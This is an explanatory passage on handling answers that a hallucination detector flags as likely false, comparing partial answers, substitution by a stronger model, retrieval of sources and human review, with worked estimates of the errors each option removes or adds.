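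A model could also give a partial answer. Finance.ua's *Вчені розробили метод, який може навчити ШІ казати «я не знаю»*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a University of Miami method with this aim. The method measures how much a model's token probabilities change under small disturbances, and estimates the probability of answers the model could have given but didn't. The researchers ran 116 experiments with Mistral, Falcon and Llama models and report better detection of unreliable answers than with their earlier methods. They hope a model could eventually list its most likely answers or ask for more context. Such a list would help someone who asked about sotorasib, where the model's likely answers are two protein variants, but a list of the three most likely dates for Kalai's birthday would be nearly worthless.

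Replacing flagged answers with a stronger model's answers reduces errors only if the stronger model gets fewer of those questions wrong than the original model did. When 5% of all answers are false, the 2,300 flagged answers contain 400 errors, and a stronger model that got 10% of those questions wrong would cut the number to 230. When 1% are false, the 2,060 flagged answers contain only 80 errors, and the same 10% error rate would raise the number to 206. The stronger model's error rate may also be higher on flagged questions than usual, because the detector tends to flag hard ones.

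**Retrieving sources** is the natural response to a suspected fabrication, because a search can supply a fact that both models lack. A false alarm then leads only to an unnecessary search, provided that the model keeps its original answer when the documents don't contradict it. If it changes true answers after reading irrelevant documents, retrieval can add errors, just as a poor second model can. Retrieval also won't fix every error, since outside knowledge corrected only a minority of the persistent errors that Kim and colleagues studied.

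Flagged answers could go to a human reviewer. At three minutes each, checking all 2,300 would take 115 hours, or about 17 minutes per error found. At a 1% error rate, finding each error would take 77 minutes. The reviewer can save time by starting with the highest risk scores. At a 5% error rate, the 225 answers above the stricter threshold contain 130 errors and would take about 11 hours to check, or roughly 5 minutes per error.
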